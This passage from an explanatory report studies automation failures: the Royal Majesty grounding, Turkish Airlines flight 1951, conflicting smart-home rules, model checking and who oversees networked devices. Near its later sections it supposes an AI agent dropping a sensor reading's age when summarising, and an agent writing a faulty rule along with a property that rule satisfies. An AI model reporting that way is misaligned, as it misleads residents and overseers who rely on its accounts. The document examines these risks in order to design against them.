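| Hourly position on the paper chart | The GPS receiver | Officers copied the false position |
| Loran-C, a second navigation receiver | Radio stations on land | Officers treated it as a backup and didn't compare it properly |
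| Depth alarm | An echo sounder | Its setting was 0 metres, for use in port, instead of 3 metres |
| First buoy | Radar | The chief officer took another buoy for it, and glare kept him from confirming it by eye |
| Second buoy | Radar and sight | The second officer didn't see it but told the captain he had |
| Lookouts | Sight | The second officer acknowledged their reports of unexpected lights and of blue and white water, but did nothing |

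The position alarm and the hourly plot could not have caught this error because they depended on the same data. The other checks were independent, and any one of them might have caught it. At its usual setting, the depth alarm could have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared Loran-C with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. His account is hard to believe because a fishing boat's radio call at 20:42 put a cruise ship about 16 miles from the route.

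The captain visited or telephoned the bridge repeatedly and asked about both buoys, but his check depended on the answers being accurate. Nobody was alarmed until 22:20, when the ship suddenly veered. The captain ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The ship grounded at 22:25, before the helmsman could carry out the captain's order to turn. The NTSB writes that the crew missed the error for "more than 34 hours", but that is roughly the length of the whole voyage. By the NTSB's own timings, the position was unreliable for about 33½ hours.

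### Why it made sense to the crew

The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes, followed by poor training, deficient design and the second officer's failure to act. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) object that saying what people should have done doesn't explain what they did. They retrace the voyage and ask why each decision seemed reasonable at the time.

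They distinguish available information from information that people can actually observe while working. The letters "DR" were on the receiver's screen for the whole voyage, but they were about a sixth of the size of the position figures, on a small screen at a chart table behind a curtain. Officers went there to copy a position, and the one they found looked normal. Loran-C was available in the same sense, but comparing two sets of coordinates by eye takes considerable mental effort unless someone plots them both.

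The crew had also learned from earlier faults. When the ship's structure blocked the satellites for a few minutes, the map would jump around and the position alarm would sound. The company moved the antenna in February 1995, which mostly fixed the problem. The cable failure left the map stable, and Lützhöft and Dekker think the crew had come to believe that a stable map was a good one.

This explains most of the voyage better than carelessness does. Even when the second officer reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept Nantucket off the screen, he was following normal practice near a coast. It is a weaker explanation for why he reported a buoy he hadn't seen. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to him, reporting the buoy may have amounted to reporting that the ship had passed its position. Even so, the captain had asked about the buoy to get evidence from outside the navigation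 system, and the report he received was based on that system's own position.

### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010) traces the accident to a radio altimeter, which measures height by timing a radio signal's reflection from the ground. The aircraft's right-hand altimeter was correct, but the left-hand one gave a height of −8 feet, and investigators never found out why.

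On the ship a warning existed but got lost, whereas on the aircraft the left altimeter detected no fault in itself and sent −8 feet as a normal reading. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left altimeter unless that altimeter reported a failure. It was designed to cut power for touchdown below 27 feet with the flaps extended, so the false reading made it cut power at about 2,000 feet. The autopilot in use had the correct height from the right altimeter, so it kept following the path to the runway and raised the nose to maintain lift as the aircraft slowed. Both systems responded as designed to the heights they received, and together they brought the aircraft close to a stall.

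| Seconds before the stall warning | What the pilots could see or hear | What they were doing |
|---|---|---|
| About 100 | "RETARD" appears on both main displays | Starting a steeper descent |
| 71 | The third pilot mentions a radio altimeter failure | The captain confirms it |
| 24 | Speed falls below the selected 144 knots | Going through the landing checklist |
| 15 | The nose rises above its usual angle | Still on the checklist |
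| 9 | The box around the speed turns amber and flashes | Finishing the checklist and alerting the cabin crew |
| 0 | The control columns shake, at 460 feet and 107 knots | The first officer pushes the throttles forward |

The pilots knew an altimeter was faulty. The captain's display had shown −8 feet, and the false height had set off several landing gear warnings. But nothing in their training or flight manuals explained that the autothrottle depended on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was flying. Boeing's guide for preparing flights warned about using the autothrottle with a broken altimeter, but the crew had no reason to consult it because nobody had reported a fault before departure.

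For most of the 100 seconds, the pilots also wanted low power, because air traffic control had brought them in above the normal path and they had to lose height and speed. To spot the fault, they would have had to notice that the power stayed low when it should have risen, and the Dutch Safety Board considers it very difficult to notice that something hasn't changed.

The last 24 seconds are harder to explain, because both main displays showed the falling airspeed. The crew ran the checklist late, partly because of the steep descent, and the airline's rules required them to abandon the landing if they weren't ready at 1,000 feet. The first officer was new to the airline and flying under instruction, so a third pilot was on board to watch for mistakes. Just before the stall warning, the captain asked the third pilot to tell the cabin crew to sit down, so unlike the evaluator on a Navy ship,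 he had to help as well as watch.

The first officer reacted almost at once to the warning, but the reaction failed partly because the autothrottle was still on. The captain then took over the controls, which probably interrupted the first officer's push on the throttles, and the autothrottle pulled them back to idle. One of the pilots switched it off three seconds after the warning, but they didn't select full power until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled and, at about 350 feet, was too low to recover.

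### Losing track of modes

A mode is a state of an automated device that determines how the device responds to a given input. Rosenkrans (2008) reports two descriptions of mode confusion. In one, pilots think the system is in a different mode from its actual one. In the other, they don't fully understand what the system does in a given mode. The ship's officers knew what "DR" meant but didn't know that the receiver was in that mode. The pilots of flight 1951 could have read "RETARD" on their displays, but they had learned nothing that connected it with the altimeter they were discussing.

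The psychologists Nadine Sarter and David Woods did much of the early work on this problem. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, combined an account of pilots' experience with the flight management system, the computer that guides an airliner along its route, with an experiment on how well pilots understood it and kept track of it. Lützhöft and Dekker summarise three conditions from this line of research that make people more likely to be surprised by automation:

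- The system acts without an immediate instruction from a person.
- People's understanding of how it behaves has gaps.
- It gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

All three applied on the ship. The receiver changed mode on its own, the officers had learned the system on the job from one another, and the feedback was two small codes on a display behind a curtain. On the aircraft, the feedback was a changed word at the top of the display. The Dutch Safety Board cites research from the 1990s that found pilots don't actively look at such labels.

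The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in 1990 that the problem is poor feedback, not too much automation. A pilot who had to correct more and more to keep an aircraft steady would probably mention it to a colleague, but an autopilot can make the same corrections without alerting the crew until it reaches its limit. The argument fits flight 1951 well, because a person at the controls might have said "I have to keep raising the nose", and the captain might then have looked at the speed.

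It fits the Royal Majesty less well. According to the autopilot's data, the ship was exactly on course, so a report of how hard the autopilot was working would have shown no difficulty. For a fault like that, the feedback has to cover the quality of the data as well as what the automation is doing with it.

### The flights that went well

One objection to this evidence is that accidents are a selected sample. Automation steers more precisely than people do and doesn't get tired, but investigators don't write long reports on flights that land safely. The NTSB's marine figures have the same weakness. The agency quotes a study of 100 marine casualties in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35 percent and poor design to about a third, but these are shares of accidents, not voyages.

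The fault that led to the crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 rarely ended in a crash. Boeing estimated that in 2008, aircraft of the same family received a false radio height without a failure warning 456 times in about 8 million flight hours, or about once every 17,500 hours. Airlines reported only two cases that year in which the autothrottle cut the power as if for landing. The Dutch Safety Board also learned of six similar incidents, two of them on the aircraft that crashed, in the two days before the accident. All six crews switched off the autothrottle and landed safely, and most also switched off an autopilot.

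Pilots can notice this fault and deal with it. But six recoveries and one crash don't give a success rate, because the Board heard of four of the recoveries only after the accident had drawn attention to the problem. In those four cases the aircraft was already on the correct path and properly prepared for landing, so the crews had more attention to spare and would have noticed the low power sooner.

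The recoveries also helped to hide the danger. The crews of the two earlier flights didn't report what had happened, because the fault hadn't recurred on the return flight or they couldn't reproduce it on the ground. The aircraft's recordings showed 148 false heights over 1,143 flights, but pilots had reported only a few. Boeing had reviewed two similar cases in 2004 and decided they weren't a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to step in, and the unreported recoveries made that judgment look sounder than it was.

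Automation may well have made travel safer overall, and two accident reports can't show otherwise. Even if it has, that wouldn't excuse a receiver whose only audible warning lasts one second. It makes sense for a designer to compare such a system with the same automation and a better warning.

### Better alarms, displays and comparisons

The manual for the ship's autopilot had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested that the next step would be to automate the supervision too. The NTSB wanted some of that supervision automated, with ships' systems comparing several independent position receivers, checking their data for signs of failure and alerting the crew to any large difference. It also wanted critical alarms to continue until someone silenced them.

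It also recommended analysing each way a part could fail and what would follow, and repeating the analysis whenever connected equipment changed. Such an analysis would probably have revealed, before the ship sailed, that the "invalid" marker was going unread.

Lützhöft and Dekker are wary of using more automation to compensate for human weakness. They want automated systems to work more like team members that people can easily direct and whose activity they can follow. Displays should draw attention to changes, show what is likely to happen next, and let people recognise a problem from a pattern without calculating anything.

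A forecast of the ship's course would have been as wrong as the map, though, if the display had calculated it from the same false position. The map could instead have drawn a circle around the ship to show how far off its position might be, with the radius growing by half a nautical mile for every hour of dead reckoning. By the time of the grounding, the radius would have been almost 17 miles, and the circle would have reached roughly to the shoal. Long before that, an officer glancing at the map would have seen that something had changed. This display would still have needed software that read the marker.

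Aircraft designers have tried to move mode information to where pilots already look. One idea, tried on a Boeing 777 display, is to put a green border around each flight value that the automatic system is controlling. On flight 1951, the lack of a border around the speed could have shown the pilots that nothing was holding the aircraft at 144 knots. The Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing and the regulators to consider an audible low-speed warning, which pilots can hear while reading a checklist.

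A check that compares sensors is harder to retrofit. From 2006, new aircraft with another manufacturer's autothrottle had software that blocked the landing mode if the two radio height readings differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, couldn't use the software. Tests showed that even where installed, it couldn't always prevent the unwanted mode.

Training also matters, but courses can leave out how systems are connected. The Royal Majesty's owner hadn't bought the manufacturer's course, and the second officer had learned the system in three weeks aboard, mostly while it was working normally. Training him on a simulated failure might have helped. The pilots of flight 1951 couldn't have learned about the altimeter connection in training, because no course covered it.

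### From crews to households and AI agents

Signals can fail in homes in almost the same way. The thermostat in the cold bedroom responded to a lack of movement in the hallway as if the house were empty, much as the autothrottle responded to a reading of −8 feet as if the plane were landing. Devices that share a sensor can also make the same error, so that their agreement seems to confirm it, as happened with the ship's two position estimates.

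Attention probably declines in households too. The officers had relied on a system that had worked for more than three years, and households in the field studies lost interest in theirs much sooner. The officers had a professional duty to watch and still missed two letters on a screen for a day and a half, so households are unlikely to be better at noticing a small icon in a heating app.

Some other differences favor the resident, who had an hour and a half between waking up and the end of the block, while the pilots had seconds. A chilly room is also an obvious sign that something is wrong, whereas nobody can feel a ship drifting at half a knot. But homes have no flight recorder or investigators, so a family may never learn which signal was false, and the manufacturer may never hear about it.

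An AI agent wouldn't get bored with routine checks, but a false reading that arrives without a warning can mislead it just as easily as a crew. If a tool returns "bedroom: 20 °C" but omits that the sensor last reported three hours ago, the agent has no reason to doubt the reading. Even if the tool includes the reading's age, the agent may leave it out when it summarises the house in a sentence. A resident who reads "The bedroom is at 20 °C" then has no warning that the reading is old, like the officer looking at the map.

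Designers can test for this before anyone depends on the agent. They could disconnect the bedroom sensor, leave its last reading in the system, and ask the agent how warm the room is.

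## Can people foresee and repair what interacting rules do?

A false sensor reading can make a correct rule do the wrong thing, but rules can also interact badly when every sensor is accurate. In the flat where the robot vacuum unlocked the front door, the sensor had correctly detected movement. To foresee the result, the resident would have had to imagine three rules running one after another, set off by a vacuum cleaner instead of a person. This gets harder as rules accumulate, because a home with 20 rules has 190 pairs of rules.

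The problem is older than smart homes. *Toward user-centric feature composition for the Internet of Things* (2015) points to a long history of research on telephone services that interfere with one another. If a line has both call waiting and call forwarding, for example, the network has to determine which one handles a second caller. A phone company can set that rule for its whole network, but a household's rules may be spread across several companies' apps.

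### How rules interact

In a chain, one rule's action triggers another rule. According to Chi and colleagues, this requires that the first action cause the event that triggers the second rule, and that both rules' conditions can hold at the same time. In their example, one rule turns on the television when a voice message arrives, and an older rule opens the window when the television comes on in hot weather. Together, the two rules mean that a voice message can open the window, which Chi and colleagues call a covert rule. Someone who turns on the television remotely so they can watch a live show when they get home could let in a burglar.

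| Interaction | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | One rule's action triggers another rule | Turning on the television opens the window |
| Conflict | Two rules give a device opposite commands | When a resident arrives, one rule locks the door and another unlocks it |
| Loop | Rules keep triggering one another | A lamp coming on triggers a rule that turns it off, which triggers a rule that turns it on |
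| Race | The result depends on timing | The door ends up locked or unlocked depending on which command arrives last |
| Physical effect | Heat, light or air connects two rules | A heater warms a room until another rule opens the window |

One event can involve several of these interactions. For instance, a chain may form when one rule changes the air in a room and that change triggers another rule, and a conflict between rules often becomes a race, where the result depends on timing.

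Loops occur in real homes too. In *Can a rule be triggered by activating it?*, a thread on the forum for the home automation program openHAB, a user describes rules that fell into a feedback loop and switched the lights on and off endlessly. The user knew how to program microcontrollers but wondered whether a leftover process was still running out of sight.

### A warm, empty house

Suppose a resident has two rules. The first turns on the heating at 17:00 and keeps it on until the living room reaches 23 °C, so that the house is warm after work. The second opens a motorised window when the living room rises above 22 °C, so that it doesn't get stuffy.

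On a cold January day, the resident is working late and the living room is at 16 °C. The heating starts at 17:00. If it warms the room by 1 °C every 15 to 20 minutes, the window opens between 18:30 and 19:00, with nobody home. If the cold air then keeps the room below 23 °C, the heating runs all evening with the window open.

Checking the rules one at a time wouldn't reveal this. The heating rule can waste energy in an empty house, but it can't open a window. The window rule seems harmless in January because an unheated house won't reach 22 °C. Comparing the devices they control wouldn't help either, since one rule controls the heating and the other controls the window. The rules are connected through the room's temperature, which the heating rule changes and the window rule responds to.

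### How well people understand their rules

According to *SAFECHAIN* (2019), users of the online service IFTTT ("if this, then that") had created more than 19 million such rules by 2015, and the service ran rules 600 million times a month. A 2014 study by Blase Ur and colleagues is a standard reference for the view that people can write these rules without programming experience.

Later studies tested whether people can also find mistakes. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), an online study, 153 people predicted what ready-made rules would do. Half of the rules contained one of ten classes of bug, which involved the order of events, timing or mistaken expectations. For most classes, people found it harder to predict what a rule would do when it had a bug. People reviewing their own rules are therefore most likely to misread the faulty ones.

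McCall, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming*, surveyed 447 smart home users in the United States. In one part, 273 of them read a definition and an example of each pattern that researchers consider risky, then tried to pick the one set of rules out of four that contained it. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. For some patterns, participants tried again with new rules.

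| Pattern | Correct, first set | Correct, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Several rules cause the same action | 71% | 80% |
| Loop | 81% | 47% |
| Opposite commands at the same time | 51% | 48% |
| A rule ignores how long an action takes | 52% | 15% |
| Chain | 37% | Not tested |
| Chain with opposite actions | 31% | Not tested |

People did best when they could compare the wording of the rules, and worst when they had to work out what would happen next. They didn't always know which patterns they had misunderstood. For example, 58 percent called the chain easy to understand, but only 37 percent identified it. Unlike a resident adding a rule on a phone, the participants had just read what to look for. Experience with home automation or computing made little difference to most of the results.

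Repairing rules is even harder. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, watched 30 people do this in a simulated house with 162 devices, for 84 hours in total. Each person tried to fix five faults, such as a blind that opened in the dark or a garage door that sometimes stayed open. Of the ten people who worked without special tools, five completely fixed a light that came on too late in winter, which only required changing a time. On each of the other four tasks, no more than two succeeded.

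Everyone had taken a tutorial on the rule format, which was "if" an event happens, "while" a condition is true, "then" do something. Even so, confusion about these words appeared in 21 of the 50 sessions without tools, and none of those 21 produced a complete fix. Some participants thought "if brightness goes below level 3" applied for as long as the room was dark, but it applied only at the moment brightness fell below that level. Others added "while the clock is 10pm" to a rule to make it run at 10pm as well, but this stopped it from running at almost any other time. One wrote a rule to arm the alarm at 11pm while the gate was closed, and expected it to close the gate.

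People also imagined connections between rules. In the blind task, some added a rule to close the blind at 10pm and thought it would prevent another rule from opening it later. Some believed that rules ran in the order they were listed. Programming experience could mislead people too. Seven participants, six of them experienced, gave up on the garage door because they wanted a loop that kept checking a sensor, which the format didn't allow. A single rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting something would have been enough.

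Home Assistant's users make similar mistakes. *Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems* (2024) describes a rule meant to run after a sensor had detected no movement for a number of minutes the user had set. The user had chosen a type of trigger that couldn't read that number, and had to switch to another. A resident could easily make the same mistake with a rule that turns the heating down after two hours without movement. Other users left out conditions or wrote malformed loops.

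### Searching every path

A computer can search for harmful combinations systematically. This method is called model checking, and for the warm, empty house it works as follows:

1. The program describes the house with a few facts: whether someone is home, whether the room is above 22 °C, whether the heating is on, and whether the window is open. With two values each, they give 16 possible states.
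2. It turns every rule and every physical effect into a transition from one state to another. One transition represents the heating warming the room.
3. The owner states a property that must always hold, such as "the window is never open when nobody is home".
4. The program starts from the current state and follows every possible transition until it reaches a state that breaks the property or runs out of new states.

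For this house, it finds a path of three steps.

| What happens | Someone home | Room | Heating | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | Below 22 °C | Off | Closed |
| The heating rule runs at 17:00 | No | Below 22 °C | On | Closed |
| The heating warms the room | No | Above 22 °C | On | Closed |
| The window rule runs | No | Above 22 °C | On | Open |

Such a path, called a counterexample, gives the owner a specific sequence of events to prevent. The owner might add a condition so that the window opens only while someone is home. If the program searches again, it finds another path, in which the resident goes out after the window opens. A new rule could close the window when the last person leaves. The property would still fail for the few seconds the motor needs to close the window, so the owner would also have to allow a delay of, say, a minute.

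Even then, a race is possible. Suppose the room passes 22 °C at 18:00:00, and the command to open the window goes through a slow remote server. The resident leaves at 18:00:03. The command to close the window arrives a second later and does nothing, because the window is still closed. The command to open it arrives at 18:00:08, so the window opens after the resident has left.

Many early checkers would have missed this because their models finished one rule before starting the next. *TAPInspector* (2021) criticises that simplification and models rules that run at the same time and with delays. It also separates immediate physical effects, such as a lamp lighting a room, from slow ones, such as heating, and defines nine new types of harmful interaction.

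*TAPInspector* checks safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. In the cold bedroom, the liveness property "If the thermostat calls for heat, the heat pump eventually runs" holds because the pump starts at 19:00. But the safety property "An occupied bedroom never falls below 18 °C" fails soon after 18:00. An owner who checked only the liveness property would conclude that the heating was fine.

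Forty devices that can each be on or off have more than a trillion combined states, which is too many to check in practice. A checker therefore has to leave out devices that can't affect the property being checked. But someone who doesn't know that a vacuum can trigger a motion sensor might leave out the vacuum.

### From Soteria to rules written by AI

Soteria and IotSan, both from 2018, checked homes against properties written in formal logic. Soteria could return the sequence of events that led to a violation, while IotSan identified the rules involved. iRuler, presented by Qi Wang and colleagues in 2019, looked for patterns such as loops and conflicts, so owners didn't have to state a property first. Researchers using this approach often combined publicly available rules into artificial homes to measure how common the patterns were. This can show that the patterns arise easily, but not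 how often they cause problems in real homes.

People may not object to these interactions. When McCall and colleagues asked people about specific patterns, 41 percent always wanted to avoid rules with opposite actions, and 31 percent always wanted to avoid loops. For every pattern, about half or more said they would want it in their home at least rarely or sometimes. Some may have misunderstood the danger, but people can also chain rules deliberately. If unlocking the door turns on the hall light, the owner probably wants that.

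Palekar (2019) also distinguishes errors that a program can detect by logic alone from errors that depend on what the user meant. For example, a rule that begins "If the light turns on" is correct unless its owner intended it to apply only after six in the evening.

Stating a property avoids this ambiguity if people can state it correctly. McCall and colleagues had 174 people fill in templates such as "[state] should never be active while [state]". For a goal about closing windows in the rain, 74 percent of the answers were right, but only 28 percent were right for keeping a room below 73 °F (23 °C) at night. When the template used "I always want" or "I never want", 98 percent got the window goal right. Nobody got the temperature goal right with "Whenever … make sure that …", although people often chose this wording as the most natural in other tasks. If someone states the wrong property,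 a checker may correctly report that the home satisfies it.

Other tools give feedback while people write rules. Corno, De Russis and Monge Rofarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, present EUDebug, which warns of possible problems and lets the user step through a simulation. They report that it helped people find and understand problems in an exploratory study with only 15 participants.

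More recent work deals with physical effects and repairs. *Proactive Detection of Physical Inter-rule Vulnerabilities in IoT Services* (2024) uses deep learning to find rules that affect one another through the environment. A learned detector might notice connections that nobody thought to model, but the absence of a warning doesn't prove the rules are safe. *TAPFixer* (2024) has a fixed list of physical channels, so anyone can see what it leaves out. *Knox* (2026) deals with fixed routines, which are easier to check because they have no branches.

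Checks matter more now that language models write rules, often with mistakes. *SMH-Bench* could compare each rule with a correct version, which nobody has at home, but checking a property doesn't require one. Before installing a new rule, a coordinating agent could have a separate checker look for cases where the new and existing rules together violate the property. If the checker found one, the agent could revise the rule and try again. The resident would still have to approve the property, because an agent that misunderstood the request could write a faulty rule and a property that the rule satisfies.

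### Letting a program suggest the repair

Zhang and colleagues gave their other 20 participants tools that propose repairs. In one version, the user marks on a timeline when a device did something wrong or failed to act. The program tries adding or removing a condition, deleting a rule, and adding a new rule. It replays the relevant part of the house's history with each change and offers the changes that would have corrected enough of the marked cases. The other version identifies those moments from occasions when someone reversed an automatic action by hand.

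With the timeline, participants did significantly better than the group without tools on three of the five tasks. Many succeeded despite misunderstanding "if" and "while", because they only had to recognise a good repair. But timeline users took almost 11 minutes on average, compared with about five for the group without tools. Participants using the version that learned from manual corrections did significantly better on only one task. That version gave little help with the garage door and the gate, where the people in the house were asleep or elsewhere and corrected nothing, and it would have given little help in the cold bedroom for the same reason.

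Reviewing a program's suggestions also led to mistakes. Participants misread a word or label in 28 sessions with the timeline and 18 with the automatic version, but in only one without tools. In ten of the 100 sessions with tools, they rejected every correct repair. They could also see what each repair would have changed in the past, but checked in only nine sessions. Residents who approve rules written by an AI agent may well make the same mistakes, since they too would be reading rules they had not written.

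These tools would have difficulty with the cold bedroom. If the resident marked 17:30 as a time the heating should have started, the program might suggest another rule to turn it on then. It would count the case as fixed if the new rule would have sent the command, even though the block would have stopped the heat pump from responding. A useful rule would have started warming the bedroom by 16:20, but the program checks for the missing action only from ten minutes before the marked time to five minutes after it.

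### Tracing what happened

When nobody has foreseen a problem, the next best thing is to work out afterwards how it happened. The obvious method, sorting every device's log entries by time, can be misleading. In the cold bedroom, the thermostat lowered its target and the tariff service blocked the heat pump in the same minute. If the thermostat's clock was 30 seconds fast or slow, the order of the two entries might be wrong. Even the right order wouldn't show that one event caused the other.

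A better record links each event to the events that could have influenced it. One event comes before another if both happened in that order on the same device, if the first was the sending of a message and the second was its receipt, or if a series of such steps connects them. Two events with no such connection have no order, so the result is called a partial order. The lower target and the block are not connected in this way, so neither caused the other.

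The links show only possible influence, since a device may receive a message and ignore it. So each entry also needs provenance, a record of the data and rule that produced it. These are the main entries for the cold bedroom.

| Time | Event | Who has the record | What the entry should refer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | Last movement in the hallway | Sensor's maker | The area the sensor covers |
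| 17:00 | Target lowered to 16 °C | Thermostat's maker | No movement since 15:00, and the two-hour rule |
| 17:00 | Heat pump blocked until 19:00 | Tariff service | The timetable |
| 17:30 | Movement in the hallway | Sensor's maker | The sensor's own reading |
| 17:30 | Target raised to 20 °C, heat requested | Thermostat's maker | The movement at 17:30 |
| 17:30 | Request for heat refused | Heat pump's maker | The request and the block |
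| 19:00 | Heat pump starts | Heat pump's maker | The end of the block and the request |

The refusal at 17:30 is the most useful entry because it is the first to connect the thermostat with the tariff service. Without it, the resident has two separate accounts, each of which looks complete. A manufacturer could easily leave it out, since a log of what a device did won't necessarily include what it refused to do. The bedroom's temperature would need its own record, from a sensor in the room.

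People who help others with home automation ask for similar information. On the openHAB forum, a helper asked for the triggers, the event log and any actions that call, enable or disable other rules. An owner can supply this information when one program runs the house. In the cold bedroom case, four companies might hold the log entries, and the companies would need a common way to refer to one another's events.

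### Answering "why" and "why not"

With such a record, a program can answer "Why did the thermostat lower its target?" by following the links back to the rule and the hallway sensor. "Why didn't the heating come on at 17:30?" is harder because an event that didn't happen has no entry to trace back from. The program has to find everything that could have started the heat pump and check why each one didn't. The trigger may never have occurred, a condition may have been false, or something may have stopped the command. Here the trigger occurred and the thermostat sent the command, but the block stopped it.

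In the half hour before that, from 17:00 to 17:30, the lower target and the block were each enough to keep the heating off, so a program that tested one cause at a time might wrongly dismiss both. It should report that there were two causes and that the resident would have had to remove both.

More detail doesn't necessarily help people make repairs. McCall and colleagues asked people to repair homes that were missing a rule. In a task about windows, 50 percent wrote a correct rule when told the state of the home in which it was needed, compared with 20 percent of those shown the full sequence of events and 19 percent of those told only that a rule was missing. When the fault lay in an existing rule, the type of information made no significant difference. The seven entries in the table are therefore better suited to a technician or a program than to the resident, who could probably do more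 with a short message about the block.

A good explanation can also suggest where to begin a repair. Homola and Patkos rank conflicts from sensor readings at the bottom, through beliefs about the situation, to goals and actions at the top. They expect that resolving a lower conflict may prevent others above it. If a bed sensor contradicted the hallway sensor, the thermostat could correct its belief that the house was empty and would not change its target temperature. But the thermostat and the tariff service would still have incompatible goals, and the bedroom would still be cold.

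### What a checker can't settle

A checker can miss a danger if its model of the house leaves out a link, such as the one between the vacuum and the lock. A checker that assumed anything might affect anything would report so many impossible dangers that owners would stop reading its reports. The home's records could improve the model, for instance by showing that the hallway sensor often responds when the vacuum is running. They would reveal common effects, but not ones that have not happened yet.

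Services with secret rules pose a similar problem. If the tariff service publishes its timetable, the checker can include it. If the service bases its blocks on grid load, the checker has to assume that a block might begin at any time, within the contract's limits. It could then tell the resident how cold the bedroom might get, but not whether that will happen tonight.

Learned behaviour has no written rule to check. The owner of a learning thermostat could have a checker consider every target the thermostat can choose, for example from 10 to 30 °C. In the house with the motorised window, the checker would warn that the window might open, even if the thermostat had never chosen a target above 20 °C. A limit that the thermostat can't exceed would be easier to check than a prediction of what it will learn.

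An AI agent's actions are harder to foresee than those of fixed rules, because the agent may work out what to do only after it receives a request. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) draws the distinction this way: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Nobody can search an agent's future plans the way they could search a list of rules. Software can still check each command before the agent sends it, but the check would have to look ahead to the rules that the command will trigger, such as the one that opens the window.

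Finally, the people in a building may disagree about what is safe. One resident may want the bathroom window closed whenever the house is empty, while another wants it open for an hour after a morning shower, when everyone has left for work. A checker can prove that no set of rules satisfies both residents, but it can't choose between them. Kuznetsov (2022), in *Towards Intelligibility in Multi-User IoT Environments*, surveyed people about conflicts between users' rules in a shared office. Respondents wanted the system or an administrator to resolve such conflicts, and wanted to know the reasons for the decision.

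## Who must watch the network, and who answers for it?

An office can appoint an administrator to settle conflicts between people's rules, as the respondents in Kuznetsov's survey wanted, but a home rarely has one. The person who set up the devices may do part of the job, but in the house with the cold bedroom, that person couldn't remove the block on the heating and may not have known about it.

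Oversight also involves several jobs: setting limits on what the devices may do, approving particular settings or actions, monitoring the results, stopping whatever goes wrong, and investigating afterwards. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) write that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. No one involved in the cold house example has all four.

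| Task | Who could do it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | The thermostat's maker for the target, the grid operator and its regulator for the block | A limit on how cold the bedroom may get |
| Approve | The resident, who accepted the tariff | A warning of what a block does to a draughty house |
| Monitor | The thermostat's maker or an AI agent's developer, given a bedroom sensor | A duty to do it |
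| Stop | The tariff service | Any sign that someone is cold |
| Investigate | Several companies together | A shared record |

The installer isn't in the table but could have made most of these tasks easier, for example by putting a sensor in the bedroom and leaving a note saying which company can stop the heat pump. Software updates may make that note wrong after the installer has left.

The resident knows the most about the effect but has the least power over its cause. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) warn that an available takeover button doesn't prove that someone has control. The thermostat's dial is such a button. Zhu and Cai also distinguish between the person who delegates a task to an AI system, the operator who approves its actions or takes over, and the people it affects. A resident may be all three at once. A guest in the cold bedroom is only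 affected, and Zhu and Cai argue that such people need their own ways to learn what happened, challenge it and get a remedy.

### Many hands, and the nearest one

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff all had a part in how it was built and used.

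In the case of the cold bedroom, either the lower target or the block alone would have kept the heating off for the first half hour. The thermostat's maker and the tariff service can therefore each truthfully say that the heating would have been off anyway. If both excuses counted, nobody would be responsible for that half hour. It is fairer to ask what each company could have done with what it knew or could easily have found out. A thermostat maker can know that hallway sensors miss people in bed, and that German grid operators interrupt heat pumps. The operator can know that many people are at home in the early evening.

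Some sociologists doubt that responsibility belongs to separate parties. In *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, Kropp and Renner (2026) discuss a boy with a handwashing compulsion whose therapists offer him a wristband that senses stress. The therapists depend on the parents, the technicians and the sensor's data, and control none of them fully. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility arises in the relations between people and devices, and that it fragments more as a network becomes less coordinated, because the participants know too little about one another. This describes the thermostat and the tariff service well, but it is less help to a resident who wants to know whom to call, a question Kropp and Renner also raise.

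Blame can also fall too easily on one person. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it. At home, the operator might be a care worker who was the last to touch the thermostat. Residents also blame themselves, like the Nest owner who decided that his thermostat had stopped learning because of something he had deleted.

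People don't always blame the user most. Carro and Lagnado's participants often rated the AI as more of a cause than its user, but they had read what every party did. A family in a cold house may have seen only who last turned the thermostat dial. A good record of events therefore protects people from unfair blame and helps with repairs.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed conditions in 2018 for keeping autonomous systems under "meaningful human control". Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain the two conditions:

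- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

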